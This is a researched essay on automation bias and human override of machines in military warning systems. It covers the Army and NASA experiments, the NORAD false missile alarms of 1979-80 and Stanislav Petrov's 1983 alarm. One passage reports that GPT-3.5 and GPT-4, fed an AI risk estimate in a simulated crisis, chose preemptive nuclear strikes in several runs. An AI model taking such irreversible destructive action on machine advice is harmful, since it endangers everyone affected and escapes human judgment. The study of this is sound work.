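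An operator who has to take over from a computer in a hurry also lacks a picture of what has been going on. Bainbridge pointed out that operators who controlled a plant by hand often arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its condition. In a sudden takeover, there is no time for this. Making the operator keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

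If designers install a computer because it can process more factors than a person, and do so faster, the operator cannot verify its decisions as they happen. He can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge thought that if someone had to check the details, the computer would have to use a method and speed he could follow, even when a better method existed.

Bainbridge's remedies were practice on simulators, alarms, and automatic systems that fail obviously. She concluded that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at intervening. RAND's program had provided simulator practice thirty years earlier, though for crews who still did the work by hand. Bainbridge saw no useful role for a person in failures that develop within seconds. She wrote that nobody should build a process if a reliable automatic response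 was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

### The Army's test of override

The Army Research Institute paid for an experiment that compared ways of dividing one decision between a human and a computer, reported in *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems* (Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick, 1985). Twenty-four volunteers from schools and universities in northern Virginia each spent six hours identifying simulated aircraft as friendly or hostile, and earned six cents per correct answer.

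The computer used four clues, each of which was right 60 percent of the time. The volunteers could also learn to use a fifth clue, which the computer ignored. This was the side of the screen an aircraft was on, and it was right 76 percent of the time. A person who used all five clues perfectly would identify about 77 percent of aircraft correctly, compared with 65 percent for the computer alone.

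In the manual condition, the volunteers made every decision. In the override condition, the computer labeled every aircraft and the volunteers could reverse any label. In the screening condition, the computer labeled an aircraft only when at least three of its four clues agreed, and marked the rest as unknown. The main results show how often the final decision followed the fifth clue when the computer's clues split two against two, which happened in about a third of all cases. Following the fifth clue was the best choice in those cases.

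| Aircraft on screen | Manual | Screening | Override | Computer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 74.6% | 72.2% | 71.7% | 50% |
| 15 | 61.3% | 70.9% | 64.5% | 50% |

When traffic was light, the way the volunteers and the computer shared the work made no significant difference to performance. When traffic was heavy, performance fell in the manual and override conditions but not with screening. Screening's advantage over manual work was statistically clear. Its advantage over override was only suggestive, with about a 7 percent chance of a difference that large arising by luck. That advantage was also smaller in practice than it looks in the table. The best choice was wrong 24 percent of the time, so a gap of six points in best choices comes to about three points in correct identifications.

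The computer scored 50 percent by design, because its clues were split two against two and gave it no basis for choosing. Chinnis and colleagues had also ensured that people had useful information the machine lacked, which is the most favorable case for human involvement. Within that limit, the experiment is a warning against relying on human override. The volunteers could reverse any label and learned immediately whether each decision had been right, yet they let more of the computer's guesses stand under pressure. The scores do not show whether they trusted the labels or ran out of time to examine them.

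Chinnis and colleagues were at least as worried that people would trust computer aids too little. They wrote that intended users had often been reluctant to consult such aids, and they reported complaints of boredom and lack of confidence among people who worked with the Army's new Patriot missile system in its fully automatic mode. *The C3-System User*, a review of laboratory findings for military command systems that Adams, Nickerson and colleagues wrote under a 1976 defense contract, has chapters on displays, monitoring, memory, decision making, stress and interaction with computers, but none devoted to trust. Cold War programs measured crew performance far more than they measured misplaced trust. Sponsors could easily see when officers ignored a computer they had bought, but they could detect an officer wrongly agreeing with it only if somebody had planted an error.

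### Experiments that planted the error

In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues ran experiments on how operators use machine advice. NASA supported the work because of accidents in automated cockpits. The researchers named automation bias and divided it into errors of commission, in which operators follow the machine despite contrary evidence, and errors of omission, in which they miss problems the machine did not flag.

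In a study published in 1999, students flew a simple simulated aircraft and watched its gauges. Some had a computer aid that was highly reliable but not perfect, and the experimenters told them that the gauges were always right. Students with the aid caught 59 percent of the events it did not report, while students without it caught 97 percent of those events. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, its users followed it about 65 percent of the time.

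Professional airline pilots made the same kinds of error in a simulator. When a message falsely reported an engine fire, they shut the engine down even though the other instruments showed nothing wrong. Many later remembered seeing other signs of fire that the simulator had never displayed. This is a problem for investigators as well as designers, because someone who followed a machine's advice without checking it may sincerely report having checked.

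Over the same period, engineers looked for a level of automation that would keep people involved. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley counted people as out of the loop if they passively monitored a computer or if they accepted or rejected its actions. Military writers would call the second role being in the loop. The experiment in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) gave Bainbridge some support. In normal conditions, people performed best when the computer carried out the actions for them, but when the automation failed, they recovered less well than people who had been carrying out the actions themselves.

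### Recent tests with AI advice

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were somewhat averse to it, those with a little experience relied on it too much, and this overreliance leveled off among the most knowledgeable.

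*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article on AI and nuclear risk, forecasts a similar pattern. Users would be overconfident while a technology is new and heavily promoted, then become less so with experience, and perhaps even come to trust it too little. The survey only weakly supports this forecast. It compared different people at one time, so it cannot show that any one person's bias shrinks with experience. People who know a lot about AI may also differ from the rest in other ways.

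In an undergraduate thesis experiment that more closely resembled early warning, 113 people handled five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, with a minute and 45 seconds for each. Everyone saw 25 warning indicators. Two groups also saw a risk estimate, supposedly from an AI system, based on the same indicators. In the last crisis the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the estimate gave a 67 percent chance of a North Korean launch and came with a recommendation to strike first.

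Of the participants whose AI had done well in the four earlier crises, 31.4 percent launched a preemptive nuclear strike, compared with 8.8 percent of those with no AI and 9.1 percent of those whose AI had made one glaring mistake earlier. The simulation was also run on two language models that are now long out of date. Neither model launched a strike in ten runs without the AI's advice, but with it GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four.

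The difference among the human participants was statistically significant, but it depends on few people. The percentages fit groups of 35, 34 and 44, in which 11, three and four people would have launched. No group had a human adviser, so a confident colonel might have had the same effect as the AI. Following the machine was also less clearly a mistake than in Skitka and Mosier's experiment, where the students knew that the gauges were always right. A novice who has just watched an AI read 25 indicators well four times has some reason to think it reads them better than he does.

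Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that having a person supervise a machine creates a false sense of security, but she does not conclude that people should intervene more. The Navy instructs F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer handles it better and a pilot's corrections make a crash more likely. An experiment that plants only machine errors will miss the harm people can do by intervening, because distrusting the machine is always the right choice in such an experiment.

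### Students, online samples and duty officers

Trained people have sometimes behaved like students in these experiments. RAND's Air Force crew learned to cope with rising traffic much as the college students had, and airline pilots followed false messages as Skitka's students did. So it would be unwise to assume that selection and training remove automation bias. But a figure such as 31 percent depends on the wording of the crisis, the time limit and how the AI behaved beforehand, so it is not a reliable estimate for a command post.

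The invented crises also combine jobs that real organizations separate. A warning officer assesses a report and passes it on, and someone else decides whether to fire. The simulation imitated the 1983 situation of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who had to decide what to tell his superiors. Volunteers who choose a nuclear strike in a survey know that nothing will happen, and a real officer might be far more careful. He would also be under much more stress and have less chance to inspect the evidence, and both could make him more likely to accept the machine's answer.

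The volunteers in the crisis simulation may have differed most from real officers in experience. They saw the AI succeed four times within minutes, while an officer may watch a warning system work for years. If long success increases trust, the experiment understates the danger. But officers also saw their systems fail. At NORAD's estimate of two or three faults a year, each of five crews sharing the watch would have encountered one about every two years. One failure made the volunteers skeptical, but they had seen it only minutes earlier, and no experiment here measured whether that skepticism would last until the next failure.

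## False missile warnings at NORAD and the inquiries into them

In 1979 and early 1980, the officers who watched for a missile attack on the United States held about seven telephone conferences a day about suspicious signals or changes to a sensor. Nearly all ended without anyone senior hearing of them. On a few occasions, though, a false warning led bomber crews to start their engines, or fighters and airborne command posts to take off. Two senators, Congress's auditors and the Pentagon investigated, and the government has since released many of the memos that officials wrote in the days after the alarms.

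### From the sensors to the command posts

In an attack, infrared satellites would first detect the heat of the rocket motors. Radars would then track the missiles. PAVE PAWS radars on the east and west coasts would detect missiles launched from submarines, and several minutes later the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) would detect missiles launched from Soviet territory. PARCS, a radar in North Dakota left over from the Safeguard project, would detect those missiles near the end of their flight.

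Hart and Goldwater explained to the Senate that this data reached the command posts by two routes. The satellites and the PAVE PAWS radars sent data directly to all four posts. Most other radars sent data only to NORAD, whose computers analyzed it and sent the results to SAC, the Pentagon's command center and the alternate center in Maryland. An officer at SAC could therefore compare two displays for a submarine attack, one fed by the sensors and one by NORAD, but he had only NORAD's figures for the BMEWS radars' count of land-based missiles.

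NORAD's equipment sent the other posts a continuous message to show that the lines were open. The message had the same form as a real attack message, but with zeros in place of the numbers of missiles.

When a signal looked suspicious, duty officers at the four posts began a missile display conference to work out what it meant. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started preliminary steps to protect the forces. The president would have joined only at the last stage, a missile attack conference, which nobody had ever convened.

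The duty officer at Strategic Air Command (SAC) had orders to alert bomber crews on any indication of attack, because a submarine-launched missile might reach the bombers on the ground within minutes.

Dual phenomenology, the requirement that two kinds of sensor detect an attack, works well against false alarms from natural events. Sunlight on a cloud may look like a rocket plume to a satellite, but it will not produce a radar echo that moves along a missile's path. The rule works against computer faults only if officers can see the sensor readings separately from the computers' output.

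### Thousands of conferences and no attack

Hart and Goldwater published counts for the 18 months from January 1979 to June 1980.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January-June 1980 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display | 1,544 | 2,159 | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 | 147 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The routine figure covers conferences that officers called because somebody had moved or reset a sensor, and others that followed the detection of something physically real. It is therefore not a count of errors, and it excludes faults inside the computers.

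The 147 conferences on possible threats average 98 a year. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a real Soviet attack was one in 1,000 each year, and that an attack would have produced one such conference. In 1,000 years there would be about 98,000 of these conferences, one of them about a real attack. An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right almost every time but would miss the real attack.

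Confirmation from other sensors changes the odds a great deal. Suppose a second kind of sensor supports 99 percent of real alarms and one in 1,000 false ones. Its agreement then multiplies the odds by 990:

$$\frac{1}{98{,}000} \times \frac{0.99}{0.001} \approx \frac{1}{99}$$

Even after one confirmation, the chance of a real attack is only about 1 percent. Confirmation from a third sensor of the same quality would raise it to about 91 percent. But this calculation, like Ward Edwards's scheme for combining reports, fails if all the reports came through one faulty computer.

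The result also depends on the political situation. If officers thought there was a one-in-100 chance of war in a given week, about one possible-threat alarm in 190 would be real that week. An officer who had rightly learned to doubt alarms in peacetime would then need to treat each one as about 500 times more likely to be real, even though it might look the same on the screen.

### Falling rockets and a Soviet exercise

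The warning system mistook real objects for missiles from the beginning. In October 1960, a BMEWS radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which led to a report of a missile attack. According to the National Security Archive, people quickly realized it was false.

The October 1979 alarm took longer to resolve. At 4 a.m. on October 3, the Pentagon's command center put Colonel William Odom on a threat assessment call. Odom was military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. One of three West Coast radars had indicated, with high confidence, that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that it was "very chilling" to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system, and to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

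The duty officer should technically have started a different call, a NUCFLASH conference, which would have brought in Brzezinski, Defense Secretary Harold Brown and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. He considered it, but no second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact passed. The object was a spent rocket body falling out of orbit. According to the National Security Archive, the radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, had registered it as a missile.

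Waiting for the impact time was reasonable for one missile apparently heading for the sea, but it would be a poor way to check a large attack. NORAD's confidence in its equipment did not help either, because a radar that is working perfectly can still mistake a falling rocket for a missile. A few weeks earlier, PARCS had reported another track with high confidence. The track was accurate, but it was also of a falling space object.

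The warning on the night of March 14, 1980, Washington time, came from real missiles, which the Soviet Union had launched near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, during troop training. Early in a flight, computers can only estimate a range of possible landing points, called a threat fan, and one missile's fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, once officers had determined that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. He thought they had been prudent to convene it. Odom mentions two missiles, while Hart and Goldwater count four.

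A computer mistake in the PARCS system had already caused one such conference, lasting seven minutes, in June 1978. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, called it the third of that year. So the four conferences in the 18 months that Hart and Goldwater covered do not show that the system had suddenly become worse.

### Test data on the live system, November 1979

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's displays showed a mass missile attack. A test scenario had entered the live warning system, and NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false. The system automatically sent it to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain. Brown explained the incident in a memo to President Carter, and *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) recommended passing the memo on to him.

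The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference. According to Brown, officers at SAC and the Pentagon saw within a minute that something was wrong, because they had direct links to the sensors. NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none. The participants judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

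By then NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, had taken off without the president.

Later accounts differ on how serious the alarm became. Brown wrote that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. According to a 2020 posting by the National Security Archive, the warning screens showed 1,400 missiles, and eight minutes after they appeared NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway".

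Brown had better access than later writers, but he was defending his department. NORAD briefers told Senator Hart that they had thought almost from the start that the alarm was very likely false. If NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, Brown's account of people promptly correcting a machine fits the other command posts better than it fits NORAD.

The press reported that a technician had loaded the wrong tape, and that version still circulates, but NORAD never established that this had happened. A review board spent four months on tests, the last on February 14, 1980. Investigators knew what kind of data had reached the displays but not how it had got there. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, then told the Air Force chief of staff that his investigators could not reproduce the failure of a device called the Message Generator Recorder. He left open whether the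 cause was human error, computer error or both.

Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He complained that, according to reports, nobody had told Carter or other responsible officials, including the defense secretary. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, considered the message the start of a propaganda campaign, and the American reply called it "inaccurate and unacceptable". But Carter made a similar complaint on a memo from Brown, printed in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*, writing that the event was "a serious mistake" and that he should have heard about it immediately.

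Brown assured Carter that such an incident could not happen again, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without coordination and warning. Test data passed as real twice more within four months. On March 5, 1980, the computer at a PAVE PAWS site not yet in service processed a simulated target as real and sent it to NORAD. The next day, a wrongly set switch at a satellite ground station in Australia let test data through. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) includes one version in which the operator in Australia set the switch wrongly and another in which staff at Buckley in Colorado had ordered the wrong setting.

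A general was watching each test, NORAD recognized both errors quickly, and no forces reacted. The new precautions had limited the consequences but had not kept test data out of the live system. Even so, Hartinger wrote on March 14 that "stringent safeguards" would prevent it from happening again.

### Twos among the zeros, May and June 1980

The next fault was in the equipment that formatted NORAD's messages to the other posts. On May 28, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and at nearly the same time 9,000 appeared at the alternate center in Maryland. Displays at NORAD and the Pentagon showed none. Nobody took any alert action, but NORAD began a technical investigation.

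It had not found the cause when the fault returned on June 3, at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington. The account below combines Hart and Goldwater's narrative with two internal documents. *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980) is Brown's June 7 report to Carter, and *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980) is a NORAD talking paper.

| Minutes after first false display | Event |
|---|---|
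| 0 | SAC's display shows two submarine missiles, then 200 |
| 2 | SAC sends crews to their bombers and tankers to start the engines |
| Soon after | SAC's display clears, and the crews shut down the engines but stay aboard |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a missile display conference |
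| 15 | NORAD judges the information false |
| 24 | The duty officer upgrades the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

Early in the false alarm, SAC telephoned NORAD and learned that NORAD had no sign of submarine missiles. At one point the Pentagon's display showed 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly landed already. The Atlantic Command added to the confusion by wrongly reporting submarine missiles a few minutes before the alarm ended.

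In Washington, the president's airborne command post taxied into position for takeoff. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated, the missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's display by then and the senior watch officer told the aircraft to hold. The Pacific Command's aircraft did take off, after NORAD had judged the warning false, and stayed up for several hours.

Hart and Goldwater concluded from interviews that officers at all the posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and officers at different posts were seeing different attacks. Hart and Goldwater also found "an air of confusion" afterwards, while the officers searched for the source.

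NORAD then installed software to catch the error and returned to the June 3 computer setup, hoping to reproduce it. On the afternoon of June 6, SAC's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles. Seconds later, the Pentagon saw six and the alternate center saw 2,020. The new software did not stop the false messages. Two minutes after the first display, SAC again sent its crews to start their engines. NORAD rejected the warning almost at once, and the missile display conference ended after four minutes, but false numbers kept appearing for another ten minutes. SAC stayed on alert until 17 minutes after the first display.

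The sources also differ slightly about that afternoon. Hart and Goldwater put the first display at 3:38 p.m., 11 minutes earlier than in Budura's chronology if his times are Greenwich time. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, counted June 6 as a fifth threat assessment conference in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981). That is probably a mistake, because a White House memo from the same day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that officers contained the alarm below that level, and Hart and Goldwater do not list June 6 either.

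One of the best-known stories about these alarms may date from June 1980, not November 1979. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. In 2012 the National Security Archive dated the calls to November 9, 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dated them to June 3, 1980.

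Gates's account fits the June alarm better. The hour matches, the alarm lasted long enough for three calls, and the Archive's later posting quotes Odom on the June 3 conference: "I monitored the call last night – eerie". But Gates was retelling what Brzezinski had told him, and his missile counts do not exactly match the figures for either night.

### Findings and repairs

Investigators traced the May and June alarms to a multiplexer, a device that put the results of NORAD's analysis into message form. A 46-cent chip had apparently failed and was putting 2s at random among the zeros in the line-checking message. NORAD's own screens received their information by another route and never showed the false numbers, so NORAD could truthfully tell SAC that it saw no missiles while its equipment was reporting thousands of them.

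The diagnosis explained only some of the false counts. A fault that only turns zeros into 2s can produce 200, 220 and 2,020, but not the 9,000 reported on May 28 or the six reported on June 6. If the equipment coded each digit as four bits, one wrong bit would turn a 0 (0000) into a 2 (0010), but turning it into a 6 (0110) or a 9 (1001) would take two. Contractors and laboratories ruled out tarnish on the chip's pins, and one analysis attributed the fault to the chip itself. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark in the margin.

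The message design mattered more than the chip, because engineers had given a line check the form of an attack report, so one bad component could produce a false warning. NORAD replaced the zero-filled messages with an ordinary communications test message. It also added an alarm that would sound in its command post whenever a real warning went out, and a display of what it was sending. GAO reported that NORAD's commander now had to release every outgoing warning.

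NORAD's engineers also added a cyclic redundancy check. The sending computer calculates a short number from the contents of a message and attaches it, and the receiving computer repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. With a 16-bit number, for example, a randomly garbled message has about one chance in 65,536 of passing. The sender has to calculate the number before the message reaches any equipment that might corrupt it, because if the faulty multiplexer had calculated it after inserting the 2s, the false message would have passed. So NORAD also wrote programs to compare the outgoing message with the data that had gone into it.

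In the meantime, NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. The backup gave all the command posts the same information, but NORAD lost some of the displays it used to assess an attack in detail. The posts also kept a telephone line open continuously so people could overrule a false display by voice.

Before the November 1979 alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds. Staff were therefore still developing software on the missile-warning computers when the alarm occurred. The Air Force afterward built a separate test center in Colorado Springs for $16 million to keep test data out of the live system.

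The most important change for the people involved was at SAC. Hart and Goldwater reported that, under most conditions, the duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. In Budura's more detailed version, SAC would wait until either NORAD expressed confidence in its system or direct sensor data arrived. The Department of Defense's progress report *False Missile Alerts* (1980) describes a conference call on June 13 to make sure all the commands understood the revised procedures. When the government released more of that report in January 2025, it still withheld the procedures.

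The inquiries disagreed about deeper causes. Hart and Goldwater blamed federal purchasing rules, under which the Air Force bought warning computers the same way it bought payroll computers. They argued that this guaranteed obsolete equipment. GAO found no evidence linking the rules to the false alarms or to the delays in NORAD's computer program, known as 427M. It blamed scattered management and a 1970 decision to make NORAD use standard military computers that were not designed to process events as they happened.

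GAO had the better evidence about the delays. By its figures, the purchasing phase took 34 months, which was normal, but putting the system into service would take another 121 months instead of the usual 30. Its auditors also traced the alarms to errors in procedure and a lack of checks on outgoing messages. The delays were still indirectly connected to the alarms, because NORAD was testing an unfinished and badly late system on live equipment.

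A White House memo published by the Office of the Historian argued against more investigation, saying that outside analysts would turn the warning system into "a circus or analysts' amusement park".

Later audits give little reason to think the repairs had solved the general problem. *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (GAO, 1985), a summary of testimony to Congress, reported that false events had not stopped. *Attack Warning* (GAO, 1986) found that NORAD and the other posts still processed data differently, so they might briefly disagree about the size of an attack. Some computers were so old that NORAD had to make its own spare parts, and many software changes took 18 to 24 months. The replacement system, once due in 1987, was now expected between 1989 and 1992. Computer scientist Alan Borning drew on the 1979 and 1980 alarms in a survey of computer reliability and nuclear war.

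### Whether the human part worked

After the November alarm, Brown wrote that the system's design allowed human judgment to override computer mistakes. On June 13, he sent Carter *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), a memo suggesting answers to questions about the alarms. He wrote that "human safeguards" would catch every false alert, whatever its source, and that there was "no chance" anyone would take an irretrievable step on ambiguous computer data. Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war in June. GAO's auditors, however, wrote that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis".

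Brown had been more worried in his June 7 memo to Carter than he was in the June 13 memo. He wrote that the alarms had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation "very serious". He wanted officials to be "brutally honest internally" but to make the repairs with little publicity. The two memos are consistent, because Brown distrusted the computers and trusted the people throughout. But a few successes cannot support a claim as strong as "no chance". Even a record of correctly rejecting all 147 possible threats would not rule out failure, since officers who failed on 2 percent of alarms would have about a 1 in 20 chance of achieving it.

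The timeline supports part of the official view. Nobody launched a weapon, and no alarm reached the stage that would have included the president. In November and June, officers used direct sensor data that contradicted the computer. Brown's estimate that the right people recognized the June alarms as false within two or three minutes is consistent with what NORAD told SAC by telephone.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, disputed the official lesson of the false alarms in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He treated them as "normal accidents", failures to be expected in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to intervene. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan argued that officials blamed a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape to avoid admitting that they had designed parts of the system badly. He also thought a false alarm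 could have had much worse consequences during Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

The record supports Sagan's argument about design. The line-checking message was meant to make the system more dependable, but it allowed a small fault to produce a report of mass attack. The November alarm resulted from testing on live equipment, a practice NORAD had already tried to stop. The coincidence he feared was also plausible, since the Kuril launches came only eight days after test data from Australia had been mistaken for real data. If both had happened in the same ten minutes, the satellites would have shown some genuine launches, and the officers would have lost their simplest reason for rejecting the rest.

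Sagan's argument explains why false alarms would keep happening, but it is a weaker guide to how likely disaster was. Several more failures had to follow a false alarm before it could start a war, and the record contains no case that could be used to estimate how likely those failures were.

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, was more concerned about the time available to confirm an attack. In *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993), he argued that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when war planners adopted an option to launch missiles while under attack. Earlier plans had relied more on confirming that an attack was in progress or had already happened.

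No alarm in 1979 or 1980 tested how a president would decide, so the timeline can only show how long people took to determine that a warning was false. The October and March conferences took about five minutes or less, and the November one took nearly six by Brown's account, about as long as the three to seven minutes' warning of a submarine attack. On June 3 the final conference ended 32 minutes after the first display, by which time a land-based missile launched at the moment of that display would have landed. Individual officers had known the warning was false much earlier. But under launch on warning, a president would have needed their agreed answer within minutes, and the June 3 process was far too slow.

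Another objection is that the staff kept acting on a display their own sensors contradicted. On June 3, SAC had direct satellite and radar data showing no submarine missiles, and NORAD told it the same, but the crews still started their engines. The Pentagon convened its first conference 14 minutes into the alarm, when NORAD could already explain that the alarm was not coming from the sensors. It raised the call to a more serious level nine minutes after NORAD had judged the data false. According to Hart and Goldwater, the duty officer wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the procedure he chose automatically started preparations for war, and an aircraft took off as a result.

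SAC's response on June 6 is harder to defend. Everyone involved knew that the equipment had produced a false attack warning three days earlier, but SAC alerted its crews just as quickly and did not stand them down until 13 minutes after the conference had ended.

SAC's orders required an alert on any indication of attack, so the alert does not show that the officers believed the display. Brown defended that policy even for warnings that later looked very unlikely. Starting engines did little harm and could be reversed, while bombers caught on the ground would be lost. The officers followed the machine against other evidence, as people with automation bias do, but the rule would have required the same of an officer who did not trust the machine at all. Brown called such alerts a necessary consequence of keeping the bombers on the ground. The Pentagon nevertheless changed the rule that summer,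 which suggests that SAC had more room for human judgment than its orders had allowed.

The change meant that SAC might lose time in a real attack if the direct sensor links failed. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers who had handled the false data so well could have dealt with a real attack that began with similarly confusing signals. Brown feared that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one. Neither the senators nor Brown could resolve these concerns from the record, because every alarm in it was false.

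## Soviet testimony on false warning and automated retaliation

The Soviet Union had its own missile-warning network, but most files on its false alarms are still closed. Outsiders know about them mainly from retired officers and weapons designers who talked to journalists and Western researchers years later. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) collected such interviews for the Pentagon as "testimonial evidence". These witnesses know things that no Western analyst could have seen, but they also forget, and some have a reputation to defend.

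### The alarm of September 26, 1983

Oko ("eye") was the satellite part of the Soviet early-warning network. Its satellites viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, describes frequent breakdowns. Only seven of the first 13 satellites worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried a charge that destroyed it if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 were destroyed this way before engineers removed the charges in 1983, a year after the system went on combat duty.

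Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command at the satellites' control center, south of Moscow, when a siren went off shortly after midnight. A screen showed the word "launch", and the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". The computer then reported five missiles and changed its message to "missile strike", as Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, a 2013 interview.

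Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that the satellite on watch, the missile field at Malmstrom in Montana, and the sun were in line at that moment. High clouds over Montana could then have reflected sunlight like mirrors, sending far more infrared light to the sensor than clouds normally scatter. The computer would have counted new launches as different clouds caught the sun. The three call this a guess, since they did not know whether there were high clouds that day. It is consistent with the Soviet Union's later decision to station a satellite over the Atlantic to view the same fields from a second angle. Podvig's later article blames software that could not handle reflections. Both explanations can be true, because the program should have filtered out the sunlight.

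### What Petrov weighed and what he could decide

Petrov gave different interviewers different reasons for his doubt. He told the BBC that the alert was suspiciously strong and clear. It had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he wasn't sure that was possible in the circumstances. He described "a funny feeling in my gut" to David Hoffman of the Washington Post and said he knew the system had flaws, in an interview quoted in Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. According to Physics Today, his main reason was that the United States would have opened a war with a barrage, not five missiles.

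*Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), an Associated Press interview in the Los Angeles Times, emphasizes the ground radars, which Stanislav Petrov trusted more than the satellites and which had not confirmed a launch. He also said in the interview that he had no time to think about starting a third world war. He told TIME the same year that he had not wanted to be the one responsible for starting one, in remarks reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

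Petrov can't have learned much from the radars by the time he decided. Forden and colleagues write that they gave at most about 15 minutes' warning, and a missile from Montana takes about 30 minutes to arrive, so the radars would have shown nothing for the first 15 minutes even if the attack was real. According to Peace Magazine, Petrov decided in less than five minutes. Over-the-horizon radars, which were supposed to detect launches directly, never worked well enough to be useful. Petrov may have remembered the blank radars as a reason for his decision because they later confirmed that he was right. He told the BBC that he felt relief only after 23 minutes, when nothing had happened.

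Petrov's center validated satellite warnings and passed them to the main early-warning command center. He controlled no weapons. The rules required him to go by the computer's readouts but set no limit on how long he could think. The Sun Journal reports that he had written the emergency protocol himself. He could tell his superiors whether he believed the alarm, but he probably could not have kept it from them. Peace Magazine says that an alert had gone to the General Staff automatically, and Forden and colleagues consider this possible because headquarters seems to have been calling him for more information.

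He telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. Some accounts say he reported nothing, including the BBC article's own opening and *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade* (Getto, 2026), an opinion piece on military AI. That version seems to come from confusing not reporting an attack with not reporting anything.

Petrov's superiors first praised him and then reprimanded him over his paperwork. He thought the investigators wanted a scapegoat for a system that its builders had rushed into service, so he had a reason to stress its faults. But the story doesn't depend on him alone, because his former commander, General Yury Votintsev, made it public after the Soviet Union collapsed.

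### Whether the Soviet Union would have fired

Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and specialist on Russia's nuclear forces, told the Associated Press that Soviet leaders would have waited for the radars even if Petrov had reported an attack. The popular version, in which Petrov prevented a nuclear war, assumes that they would have launched on warning. Podvig concluded from the satellite network's history that it had only a limited role in nuclear operations. The Soviet Union never had sensors covering every possible launch area, and it wanted above all to detect a massive attack.

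The command centers of the early-warning army, the Air Defense Forces and the General Staff were three more steps between Petrov and the political leadership. Even if all three had accepted the alarm, on one reading of Soviet planning the leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command to ready the forces, and the missiles would have stayed in their silos until nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet soil. According to a Russian writer's account on the site Russian Defense Policy, the General Secretary, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff would have had to decide to launch, and then someone would have had to enter the codes and the missile crews would have had to turn their keys.

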